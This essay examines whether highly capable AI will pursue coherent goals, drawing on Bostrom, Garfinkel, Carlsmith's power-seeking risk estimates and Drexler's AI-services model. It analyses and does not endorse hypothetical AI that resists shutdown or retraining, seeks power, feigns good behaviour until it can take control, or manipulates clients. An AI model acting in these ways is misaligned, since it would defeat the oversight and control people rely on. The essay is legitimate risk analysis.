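# If Capable AI Lacks Coherent Goals: Does the Risk Fall, or Move to Misuse, Accidents and Power Concentration?

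## The argument being denied, and what a denial can mean

Takeover is the best-known way in which artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe. In a takeover, an AI system far more capable than people takes control from humanity to achieve a goal of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument for this danger from the mid-2000s onwards, and it drew many people into work on AI safety. Ben Garfinkel, Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah, who also study AI risk, doubt one of its assumptions, which is that a very capable system would consistently pursue a goal.

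If those who deny the argument are right, the danger might shrink. It might instead come from people who misuse AI, from accidents, or from a small group that uses AI to gather power nobody can take back. Takeover might also remain a serious prospect for other reasons. Which of these follows depends a good deal on what exactly they deny.

### The classic argument

Writers have put the argument in different ways. Garfinkel outlined it from start to finish in a 2020 interview with Howie Lempel, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, worked out the middle of it with the most care. In outline it goes like this:

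1. Capability. People build an AI system about as capable as a person. A far more capable one follows soon after, because the system can run on more computing power and can help to improve its own code.
2. A fixed goal. The system has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and it sticks to it. Most goals that designers might write down differ in some subtle way from what they would want if they saw all the consequences.
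3. Instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would all seek power, resources and survival as means, because these help with nearly anything. A capable system works this out.
4. Takeover. People might switch the system off, and they hold resources that it could use. So it takes control from them, and its greater capability means that they cannot stop it.

In the stock illustration, as Garfinkel (2018) told it in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent system on the doorstep, with a slot for a goal. The owner inserts a note saying "maximize paperclip production", and the system takes over the world's resources and turns them into paperclips. The story is deliberately silly, and nobody offers it as a forecast.

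Bostrom gave reasons for the argument's steps about goals and convergence. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, at least in principle, on what its final goal can be. If so, intelligence alone would not guarantee that a machine is wise or kind. By intelligence he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a system can have plenty of that while its only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

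According to the convergence thesis, an agent whose goal reaches some way into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival. It also has a reason to protect the goal from alteration, since a later version with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one. It has similar reasons to seek better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Agents with modest goals are not obviously exempt. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and acquire more resources for the checks, as long as it had no better use for its effort.

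Bostrom adds qualifications that retellings tend to omit. An agent may gain too little from expansion to pursue it if it has rivals of similar power, or if it lacks the technology to use new resources efficiently. But it would behave well only as long as doing so served its goal. Bostrom warns that if the pi calculator came to expect more digits from a world without people, it would turn on them at once.

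Both theses assume an agent that already has a final goal. Bostrom asks readers to picture a graph whose axes are intelligence and goals, with each point representing a possible agent. A very capable system with no final goal has no point on that graph. The orthogonality thesis therefore separates a system's intelligence from *which* goal it has, but leaves open whether an intelligent system will have a goal at all.

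### Where skill and wanting become one thing

This gap is easy to miss partly because of the vocabulary. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) proposed replacing the word "intelligence", which people associate with honesty, modesty and other traits that a machine need not have. Their alternative was "optimization power", the ability to fulfil goals in a wide variety of environments. They renamed superintelligence a "machine superoptimizer", which they described as "very capable of achieving its goals (whatever they are)". The new term removes the associations with honesty and modesty but makes goals part of the definition. They acknowledged in a footnote that they had in mind a future design whose utility function assigns value to states of the world, not the reward-trained systems of their day.

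Two systems could be equally good at designing factories. One takes a client's brief, works out the layout, machinery and cost, hands over the drawings and stops. The other has the goal of getting factories built. Given the same brief, both might produce identical drawings, and an examiner who saw only the drawings could not tell which system made them.

If the client cancels the project, the design system's job is over, but the system that wants factories has a reason to change the client's mind, find another client, or get land and steel by itself. If the engineers propose to retrain it on hospitals, it has a reason to prevent that too. All the convergent means on Bostrom's list are useful to this system, while the design system has no use for them once it has delivered the drawings. Calling both systems superoptimizers because they draw so well leads us to attribute the goals of the system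 that wants factories to the design system.

The bundling charge is the objection that "optimization power" combines two different things, competence and coherent goal pursuit. Coherent goal pursuit means choosing actions across many situations and over a long time to bring about one stable set of outcomes. This definition is deliberately demanding. A design system that spends an afternoon searching thousands of layouts for the cheapest has a goal in a sense, but it doesn't meet the definition because its goal ends with the task.

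However, a job that grew to include buying the land, managing the contractors and handling whatever came up over several years might be hard to do without something close to coherent goal pursuit. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, uses design engineering as a test case for this reason. He grants that AI design systems fit the classic template for a dangerous agent, but argues that high-level design work breaks down into separate subtasks that are not agent-like.

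An earlier attempt to put a number on optimization power shows where the trouble gets in. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of possible outcomes and asks how small a target the system hit:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved)

If only one outcome in a million would have been as good, the system has exerted about 20 bits of optimization. The calculation requires a ranking of outcomes, but the ranking doesn't have to be inside the system. The design system can score very well on the *client's* ranking of factories. Yudkowsky notes that we can call a Toyota Corolla "optimized" by reference to what somebody values, which doesn't imply that the car has plans. He also says that we should talk about what a system wants only if doing so improves our predictions. A coin that always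 lands heads does not want heads, because saying so predicts nothing beyond "it always lands heads". The measure itself is fairly harmless, but it is a mistake to read a high score as evidence that the system has adopted the ranking as its own long-term aim.

Another objection is that the definition confuses intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains. The person replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive. In 2008, a commenter had asked Yudkowsky how his measure differed from wealth and power. This objection is separate from the bundling charge because it concerns what people can do because of their position, but both object to defining a capacity by its results. Garfinkel objects more broadly that arguments for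 AI catastrophe rely on fuzzy concepts such as optimization power, general intelligence and goals, and that it is hard to know how much evidence these arguments provide.

### Three strengths of denial

The claim that capable AI need not have coherent goals could mean any of three things, which imply very different levels of safety.

Conceptual denial is the claim that competence does not entail goal pursuit. Shah (2019) makes this claim in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. Coherence arguments had led many people to think that a superintelligent system must maximize some utility function. These arguments show that an agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs can be exploited, because a bookmaker can offer it a series of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. Shah replies that they describe how an agent that already has preferences can be consistent, but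 give no reason why a system should have preferences at all. It may act as it does simply because someone programmed it that way.

Every system can be described as maximizing something, so such a description doesn't help predict whether a machine will resist being switched off. A commenter under Shah's essay pointed out that even trousers and saucepans can be described this way.

Predictive denial is the claim that the systems people build will lack coherent goal pursuit. This is a forecast about engineering and markets, so no definition can settle it. Drexler leans toward this view, since he treats agents as one class of product among many and not as the natural form of advanced AI. Shah, by contrast, thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. So one can fully accept the conceptual denial and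 still expect roughly the machines Bostrom worried about.

Practical denial is the claim that developers can choose to leave coherent goal pursuit out of their systems. Shah is hopeful about this. He writes that the default is "not set in stone" and that researchers should look for designs that keep the economic benefits without the long-term goal, though he says he does not know how to build them. Practical denial also requires that developers who could build goal-pursuing systems prefer the safer design, possibly while competing with each other.

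Only the predictive and practical denials bear directly on how much danger to expect. The chance of takeover depends on whether people will build powerful systems with coherent goals and what those systems would do. The conceptual denial doesn't address either question. Similarly, the concept of a car doesn't require a combustion engine, but most cars in the twentieth century had one and polluted city air. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis makes combinations of intelligence and goals logically possible, but doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligent agent any goal one likes. Likewise, the logical possibility of a capable system without goals doesn't make one easy to build.

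Still, the conceptual point is indirectly useful. Anyone who relied on the definition of superintelligence to be sure it would have goals now needs another reason. Efficiency is one candidate, but such reasons can be tested against what developers do, and may turn out weak or strong.

### Four kinds of risk

Takeover risk is the chance that AI systems pursuing their own goals take control from humanity, as in the paperclip story. Discussions of the alternatives usually start with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They found that analysts were sorting AI's dangers into misuse and accidents, and argued that this left out a great deal because both categories describe only the last step before the harm.

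Misuse risk is the chance that a person or group will deliberately cause serious harm with AI. A small-scale example is a fraudster who runs automated phishing attacks with fake audio. Accident risk is the chance that AI will cause serious harm through behaviour nobody intended, whether or not the system was pursuing a goal, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

Structural risk, the category they added, is the chance that AI causes harm by changing incentives and institutions, without any single culprit or malfunction. Suppose AI makes it much easier to track the submarines and missiles that a country relies on to answer a nuclear attack. In a crisis, that country would have a new reason to strike before it loses them. This could lead to nuclear war even if no AI system launched a weapon or malfunctioned, and no malicious person had gained control of one.

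Zwetsloot and Dafoe have no separate category for takeover, which would count as an accident under their definitions because nobody intends it. But the dispute about goals concerns takeover in particular and has little to do with accidents such as car crashes, so it makes sense to treat takeover separately and use "accident" for unintended harm in which no system seizes control. Power concentration, where a few people gain lasting and unaccountable control with the help of AI, can also fall under more than one category. A coup carried out with AI's help would be misuse, while a market that becomes a monopoly because AI favours big firms would be structural.

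Real cases are harder to classify. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed someone, and the first commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death could be called an accident or a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is "structural" until someone has drawn a boundary. One workable boundary reserves the label for harms that need neither ill intent nor malfunction. The Uber death then counts once, as an accident, with the pressure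 on the engineers as one of its causes.

### Falling, moving, and changing one's mind

Whether the risk falls or moves depends on two quantities. Total risk is the overall chance of a catastrophe from AI, and the risk mix is the share of that total that comes from each route. Because the shares must add up to the whole, a drop in takeover's share raises the share from other routes, even if nobody has become more likely to misuse AI. Similarly, when a country eliminates malaria, heart disease causes a larger share of its deaths even if it has not become more common. Much of the talk about risk "moving" to misuse may describe only this change in shares.

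Risk moves in a stronger sense only if the chance of misuse or accident itself rises. This could happen for several reasons. A capable system with no aims of its own may serve whoever controls it, including criminals. Companies that have stopped worrying about takeover may test less. And a world that avoids takeover remains exposed to misuse and accidents. To know whether such increases would cancel the drop in takeover risk, we would have to compare their sizes.

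Lowering one's estimate of a danger is also different from reducing the danger. An engineer who rechecks the sums for a bridge and finds it stronger than first calculated will lower the estimate of a collapse, but only a change to the bridge, such as adding steel, makes it stronger. Predictive denial is like the recheck. If systems without coherent goals were coming all along, takeover was never as likely as people feared, and finding this out makes nobody safer. Practical denial is like adding steel, provided that developers act on it. The two can even work against each other, because people who expect harmless systems have less reason to work on making them harmless.

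Garfinkel mostly re-examines whether the argument is correct. Shah expects goal-directed systems unless someone finds a better way to build AI, and is mainly calling for that alternative. Drexler does both, presenting his picture of AI as a set of task-performing services as a description of where development is heading and as advice.

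## Garfinkel: takeover risk falls by more than other risks rise

Garfinkel thinks the total risk of catastrophe falls. He worries more than he once did about routes other than takeover, but his estimate of takeover risk has dropped by more. This conclusion depends less than one might expect on denying that capable systems will have coherent goals.

### Instability, lock-in and accidents

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel sorted the reasons for concern about AI into these three categories. He was speaking to effective altruists, many of whom want above all to improve the long-run future. So he asked whether the damage from each danger would last for generations, which is a hard test to pass.

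Instability covers wars and collapses. Countries may compete for the military and economic gains from AI, the balance of power may shift, and governments may misjudge each other while the technology changes quickly. Garfinkel found these concerns plausible and badly under-researched. But he also said that a mid-sized war by historical standards might have little effect on the distant future, though he admitted this sounded callous.

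Lock-in means that a decision about AI shapes the world for a very long time, as the design of the US Constitution has for more than two centuries. Garfinkel could think of few clear examples of such lasting influence apart from the major religions, and he did not expect any irreversible decisions about AI soon.

Garfinkel treated takeover as the extreme case of an accident. He objected to the order of events in the paperclip story, where a system first becomes enormously capable and then receives its goal. Machine learning works roughly the other way round. Developers start with a goal or some source of feedback, and the system becomes more capable under its influence. They have also trained systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so it isn't obvious why human preferences should be fatally hard to learn. By then, he had become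 more concerned about instability relative to accidents.

### Goals that take shape along with skill

In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel described a "deadline picture" that he mostly rejects. In this picture, AI becomes steadily more capable while a separate project tries to work out what goals to give it, and disaster follows if that project finishes late. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question thread that followed the interview, he explained why he expects work on capabilities and work on goals to stay together.

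Suppose a developer trains a simulated house-cleaning robot and rewards it only for minimizing dust. This goal is bad because it leaves out everything else the owners care about, but the developer would find that out long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it had learned to open doors. For many other jobs, a hand-written goal is so plainly inadequate that no sane developer would begin training with one. Anyone who wants to build a useful product therefore has to get better at conveying to the system what people want. A catastrophe would then require that training methods that look promising still produce a system willing to kill everyone, and that developers fail to notice until they have built it, and Garfinkel is sceptical of both.

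He also expects progress to be fairly gradual, with no clean line between narrow systems and general ones. He thinks this helps because mishaps would happen while they are still small, and developers could learn from them by trial and error. He doesn't count on the many rival systems in such a world to keep each other in check, any more than endangered gorillas should count on warring human communities to balance each other out. When a commenter considered writing a defence of the opposite view, that general AI will emerge suddenly, Garfinkel encouraged it, calling the question "one of the biggest cruxes" in how worried people are.

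None of these steps depends on the bundling charge. The dust robot could pursue its one goal with perfect consistency, and its developers would still see it misbehave in the simulator, as long as it acted on that goal while it was still too weak to do harm. But a system that understood its situation and cared about the distant future would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Small failures therefore give less warning about the systems in the classic argument than about systems without long-term goals, so Garfinkel's case is much stronger if the bundling charge is right about the systems people build.

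The charge does more work in his complaint about fuzzy concepts and in his doubts about instrumental convergence.

### An order of magnitude

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, recorded about a year before its release in July 2020, Garfinkel said that re-examining the arguments had led to "roughly an order of magnitude drop" in the chance he gave to existential safety failures. He had become more concerned about other routes, but "not enough to compensate". If someone's estimate for takeover fell from 5% to 0.5%, for example, their estimates for the other routes would have to rise by a combined 4.5 percentage points to keep the total the same.

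The other risks rise so little partly because the total counts only lasting damage. In the question thread, Garfinkel said that it seems really hard to kill virtually everyone, and that civilizations have tended to recover. The Bronze Age collapse and the fall of the Roman Empire both reversed within a couple of thousand years. He would probably give lower figures than the philosopher Toby Ord for the other man-made risks as well as for AI. When only lasting damage counts, a war that kills millions could become much more likely and barely raise the total. Someone who counts such a war as a catastrophe in its own right could accept all of Garfinkel's reasoning about takeover and still not agree that the total falls.

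Garfinkel put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. A commenter inferred that his earlier estimate had been ten times higher, at 1% to 10%, and Garfinkel thought those numbers sounded reasonable. He also said the present figure was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

Takeover risk doesn't fall to zero if the argument for it fails. Garfinkel compares the argument to a flawed mathematical proof. A proof with a gap fails as written, but the theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to prove it without the faulty assumption or in another way. Refuting the theorem would take a counterexample, and Garfinkel does not claim to have anything like one. Because he has found gaps, he gives the conclusion less support than he used to, but he allows that some of the intuitions behind it may be sound.

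How much less depends on how far a person relied on the proof. One of Garfinkel's slides suggested that the community had failed to notice important problems with the classic arguments until recently. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, replied in the thread that people there had noticed plenty of them, and that Wei Dai's own pessimism had never rested mainly on those arguments. Garfinkel agreed that others had noticed problems earlier, and cited good critiques by Robin Hanson and Katja Grace from more than a decade before. Still, he thought that many people had become sceptical only in the previous two or three years, partly because of a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano that could just as well have been written in the mid-2000s.

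Garfinkel's reply addresses the history, but Wei Dai's remark also limits whom the conclusion applies to. A tenfold drop makes sense for people who relied on the classic arguments about as much as Garfinkel had, but people who were worried for other reasons have been given no reason to lower their estimates by the same amount.

Both sides wanted a better text to argue over. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply to the 2018 talk, said that the field had no good critics and that its defenders needed to clarify and strengthen their case. Elverlin answered the interview with 80 minutes of video and a post called *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*. Elverlin also remarked that a podcast is less suited to close criticism than an article.

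### Where the 0.4% comes from

The better text was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Garfinkel's answers, with Carlsmith's replies interspersed, are in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

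The premises are all about what happens by 2070, and they concern systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world accurately enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Ratio |
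|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't avoid it but look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
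| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |
| All six together | 5.1% | 0.4% | 12.7 |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. For Garfinkel, 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.75 is about 0.4%. Carlsmith's product is about thirteen times as large.

Garfinkel named premise 3, alignment difficulty, as the most important point of disagreement, and it contributes the largest single factor, about 2.7. Later timelines contribute nearly as much, about 2.2. The last three premises multiply to another 2.2, but part of that doesn't affect whether a takeover happens. Garfinkel puts premise 6 at 75% because he thinks losing power might not always be a disaster. He imagines a system that acts as if it cares about human welfare but resists changes to itself, like a decent dictator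 who refuses to step down.

If Garfinkel had used Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty and changed nothing else, his total would have been 1.1%, still less than a quarter of Carlsmith's, so much of the gap between the two estimates comes from disagreements about things other than goals.

The timelines premise is now the most outdated. In late 2026, a 30% chance that systems of this kind become feasible by 2070 looks far too low. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics, and 2070 is still more than four decades away. If the chance is 95% instead, Garfinkel's other numbers give a takeover risk of 1.3% and Carlsmith's give 7.5%.

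That correction roughly triples Garfinkel's estimate, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of almost six. The correction may also be too small. Garfinkel's optimism relies on developers having time to learn from mistakes, and they would have less time if the systems arrived in the 2020s or 2030s rather than the 2060s. His 15% for alignment difficulty would then need revisiting too. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% within a year, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report.

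The calculation covers only power-seeking AI. It leaves out misuse, war between states and harm to democracy from automation, another of Garfinkel's concerns. It can therefore help gauge the size of the fall in takeover risk he describes, but not how much the other risks rise.

### Planners that don't want power

The row where the two men agree is the most informative for the dispute about goals. Garfinkel gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build planning systems that understand power. He expects planners, so he is not making the predictive denial described earlier, or at least not a strong form of it. But he doubts that a planner with somewhat wrong objectives would seek power.

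In his responses on Open Philanthropy's form, Garfinkel accepts one version of instrumental convergence: for the vast majority of possible goals, defined over a detailed model of the world, the best course of action involves harmful grabs for power. But developers don't pick goals at random. Garfinkel illustrates this with a toy car that can either start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine makes every possible journey available, while leaving it off allows only one outcome, so starting it is the better choice for nearly any goal about where the car ends up. Yet if people give negative feedback whenever the engine starts, the car soon learns to leave it off. Finer speed settings would multiply the possible journeys and make the engine even more useful, but they wouldn't make the training any harder.

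The toy car doesn't plan, and its trainers have only one action to discourage, so another of Garfinkel's examples is closer to the real problem. A planning system gets heavy negative feedback for anything near violence, and some for walking through the one fire exit in its training environment. In a new building, it remains peaceful but walks through fire exits. It has the wrong objectives, but it isn't seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful and conceded that his report needed to be clearer on this point. Objectives that work like rules about how to act seem less tied to power-seeking than objectives about outcomes.

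Garfinkel illustrates the bundling charge with a couch potato. Someone who plays video games all day, and who thinks about going to the gym but decides against it, is a planner and understands what power is. Garfinkel argues that readers who are told a system "plans in pursuit of objectives" don't picture such a person, but something "activist, single-minded, non-parochial". The phrase also makes safety look like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object so that their forces cancel exactly, with disaster if one is slightly out of place, though nobody thinks a person's laziness depends on that kind of balance.

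Carlsmith replied that a couch potato does have objectives, and would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. The hard part is building something equally harmless that outperforms people at science, strategy and persuasion. Extreme ability might make even modest wishes worrying. But he conceded that people who are brilliant at science can be quite like couch potatoes in other respects.

The bundling charge supports Garfinkel's estimate by removing a reason to think that power-seeking is the normal result of building a capable planner, but it doesn't show that harmless planners are the normal result. Garfinkel says much the same about his own comparison with trousers. Anyone can make an explosive pair by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to explosions by mistake, whereas planes that nobody has made safe do crash. He regards it as an open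 question where AI that kills everyone falls between the trousers and the planes.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagree most sharply over which problems feedback can correct. Garfinkel sees a long series of intermediate behaviours between a helpful assistant and a competent world conqueror, including clumsy attempts at conquest that people would notice and punish. Carlsmith worries more about good behaviour with bad reasons behind it than about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour. A system might act well now in order to gain power later, and training would then reinforce the bad reasons. He calls this a fairly specific story, and says he would feel a lot better if he knew it was never going to happen.

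Garfinkel conceded that planning makes such surprises more likely. A system that learns to take over by practice has to fail in public many times, but one that plans the takeover in an internal simulation may not. He was unsure whether ordinary neural networks would develop powerful planning by themselves, but said the evidence to look for was models doing dramatically better with more "time to think".

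That evidence now exists. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which greatly improves their results in mathematics and programming. Developers trained them to do this, so it is only partly the spontaneous planning that Garfinkel had in mind. Some of the reasoning is in text that people can read, which eases his worry about hidden simulations as long as the text reflects what the model is really doing. On balance, the evidence moves his argument towards the case he found more dangerous.

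This evidence bears less on another of his reasons for optimism. Garfinkel would bet that automated engineering will be spread over many distinct parts, much as thousands of people and many separate pieces of software built the International Space Station. He would be more optimistic if any tendency to seek power came only from the way those parts interact, because measures such as keeping humans involved at certain points would work better. Carlsmith agreed but warned that much of the important thinking might still happen inside the parts.

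## Drexler: AI services change the risks without removing them

Like Garfinkel, Drexler expects the work of advanced AI to be spread over many distinct parts, but he is more explicit about what could still go wrong. He thinks the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable, so in his account the danger mostly shifts to what people choose to do with them. He still lists takeover as a risk and thinks some of the other dangers may arrive sooner.

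### From single tasks to general intelligence

Drexler starts from the fact that AI research and development consists of many tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, none of which requires universal competence. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can eventually do these too, and automating each one speeds up work on the rest. In a 2018 talk, Drexler pointed out that AI systems were already better than human designers at putting together some neural networks. The classic argument also has an accelerating loop, but in Drexler's version no system has to rewrite itself. The field gets better at producing AI, as it does now, with fewer and fewer people doing the work.

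The loop produces services, which are systems that perform bounded tasks in limited time and with limited resources. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, because these help with difficult texts, but it only turns one string of characters into another. Drexler argues that acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown would not improve the translation and would waste computing time, so developers who optimize the system harder should see less of this behaviour.

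The collection of services is general, though a single service such as a translator is not, because one of the services develops new ones. If no system exists for a task, someone can order one. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, and "comprehensive" is meant to correspond to "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

Drexler's scheme for engineering design shows how the parts could fit together. Suppose a city wants a footbridge. One component talks with the officials and turns their remarks and sketches into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into specifications, such as the span, the load and a limit on cost. Some services then propose designs in a loop with others that simulate them in high winds or under a crowd and score the results. The officials choose from several good designs with different trade-offs between price, durability and looks. Other systems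 screen the chosen design before anyone builds it, and developers use experience with the finished bridge to improve the next version of the service. Human engineers already organise their work in roughly this way. Each component does its own part of the work, and none has the task of getting the bridge built.

Drexler argues that a group of AI services need not amount to one large agent. He starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that anyone whose choices under risk meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. A single service can meet these conditions trivially, since a system that acts only once cannot contradict itself. But the result doesn't carry over to groups, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of separate agents. Some services also have opposed jobs, as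 when one proposes a bridge and another looks for ways it could collapse. And a client who distrusts one service can consult its competitor, an option we leave out if we model the two as a single agent.

This shows that a pool of services *need not* act as one agent, which is weaker than showing that it won't. Drexler concedes that evolution built powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, and says that the same thing happening by accident in AI "must be a real concern".

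### Five risks that remain

Drexler covers the remaining dangers in a separate chapter, "The AI-services model brings ample risks". The chapter takes up about four of the report's roughly 200 pages, and he has thought through some of its remedies much more than others.

Drexler begins with people who build dangerous agents on purpose. Services that can develop anything can also develop a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, and he thinks so many people want to create AGI that somebody will do it "unless actively prevented". His remedy is the most developed of the five and takes up several other chapters. He hopes that by the time such agents appear, people will already have superintelligent services for monitoring, security and strategic advice, as well as models that predict which actions people would disapprove of. People who had prepared well could then contain an agent they don't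 trust. This depends heavily on the defences being in place before anyone builds such an agent. A large laboratory might be content with services, but a struggling start-up has more reason to gamble on an agent.

Drexler deals with bad actors in one paragraph. AI services are neutral between uses, so they would help some people do intentional harm and help others detect it and defend themselves, though nothing in his model implies that defenders will keep up. He calls for the study of "novel policy options" without describing any. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander noticed how little space Drexler gives the problem, and guessed that Drexler expected the usual processes, or well-meaning people with their own AI services, to handle it.

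AI services can be disruptive even when no one uses them maliciously. One person's use of a service may threaten another person's job, privacy, business or military security. Drexler offers no technical remedy for these conflicts, because both sides can have legitimate interests, and he leaves them to politics, law and economics.

Seductive and addictive uses of AI are even harder to address, because the people they harm often welcome them. Drexler mentions addictive games, filter bubbles, and the chatbot XiaoIce, which was trained partly to make conversations last as long as possible. He calls the questions these raise "potentially intractable".

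Drexler offers a partial remedy for manipulative advice. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 to a client, who has a 50% chance of accepting it. Plan B would be worth only 8, but an adviser can present it so persuasively that the client has a 90% chance of accepting it. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, an adviser trained to produce results scores an average of 5 for A and 7.2 for B, so it learns to push B. If developers instead score each plan by how well it would turn out *once accepted*, A scores 10 and B scores 8, and the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. But developers have to want this kind of adviser, and Drexler himself expects competition to favour whichever one clients find most appealing.

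The last risk is that coupled services start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler offers a research agenda more than a remedy, proposing work on how to design stable and transparent systems and on how agent-like behaviour arises. He is fairly confident that developers will notice surprising behaviour and avoid the designs that produce it, a view that resembles Garfinkel's trust in trial and error.

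Elsewhere in his report, Drexler grants that an economy of AI services would show something like Bostrom's convergent goals. Useful software tends to survive, competition improves technology, and services that people pay for bring in resources. He calls these tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and compares seeing a superintelligent will in them to attributing a will to an ecosystem. That seems right, but it is only partly comforting, because a system can do harm without having a will, as a fishing industry does when it empties a sea of fish.

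Takeover risk therefore remains in Drexler's model, mainly because people could build agents deliberately or agency could arise by accident. The other three items are misuse or structural risks. He gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from his account whether the total risk falls. He does say that automated research could make conventional risks such as failures, abuse and economic disruption arrive sooner than people expect, and perhaps in more acute forms. Those risks would then increase in absolute terms, even if the total fell.

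### Would anyone still want an agent?

Drexler's optimism about avoiding an AI takeover rests largely on the claim that agents add little once AI services exist. He argues that an AGI agent would still need components that plan, design and test, and that enclosing them in a single agent doesn't make them easier to build. Since comprehensive services include every capability by definition, an agent cannot add any.

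The definition is less conclusive than it seems, because an agent could still be cheaper or faster. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo objects that more powerful individual services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that complex tasks split up neatly. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and it is hard to see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo also argued that if many services need the same faculties, building those faculties once is more efficient. Something also has to coordinate the services, and an overseer that allocates work over long periods needs broad knowledge and strong planning. If it has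 goals of its own, it can use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the split version can compete.

Alexander had three related doubts. The first was that planning a defence against a nuclear attack seems to require common sense drawn from thousands of other domains, because there are few past examples to train on. Drexler replied that such reasoning may need new architectures but is still a service. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train. A system that learns by acting in simulated worlds, a bit as humans evolved, might pick up agent-like drives. In his report, Drexler accepts that this sort of training may be essential for general intelligence. He argues that it can teach human-like skills without human-like life goals, and that developers could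 extract the skills into safer systems, though he admits that it "brings unique risks". Drexler has less of an answer to Alexander's third question, which was whether a system can think well without choosing what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to try first, all of which look rather like agency.

Events since 2019 have partly supported Ngo. Alexander, explaining the services model, said there was no reason to write a single AI that both translates and plays Go. The leading models of 2026 translate, write software, prove theorems and operate other programs, so anyone who took services to mean a separate narrow system for each job was wrong. But Drexler has since explained, in an essay on what he calls the open agency model, that dividing labour doesn't require dividing competence. The same broadly capable model can propose a plan in one role and audit it in another. He opposes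 merging planning, decision-making, execution and auditing into one opaque process, which he thinks would have serious drawbacks and simplify nothing. By 2025, in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he was describing even being a generalist as "a specialized role".

This is a good answer to the objection that understanding doesn't split into parts. But it also puts Drexler on the first horn of Ngo's dilemma, because the components are very powerful and he cannot take their safety for granted. He has to rely on people keeping the important decisions and on the components checking one another.

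### Who decides, and who checks

Drexler expects people to keep the important decisions because competition gives them little reason to hand these over. He admits that competition does push people to hand over tactical decisions, as in missile defence or high-speed trading, where a human who stops to approve each step loses. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader can benefit from its ability without giving up the choice. Even when a crisis requires speed, people can approve a strategy in advance that includes fast responses, as American nuclear planners have done for decades. In his 2018 talk, Drexler imagined commanders asking for options that trade military effect against civilian deaths and international opinion, and said that such people "would not want to give up their power".

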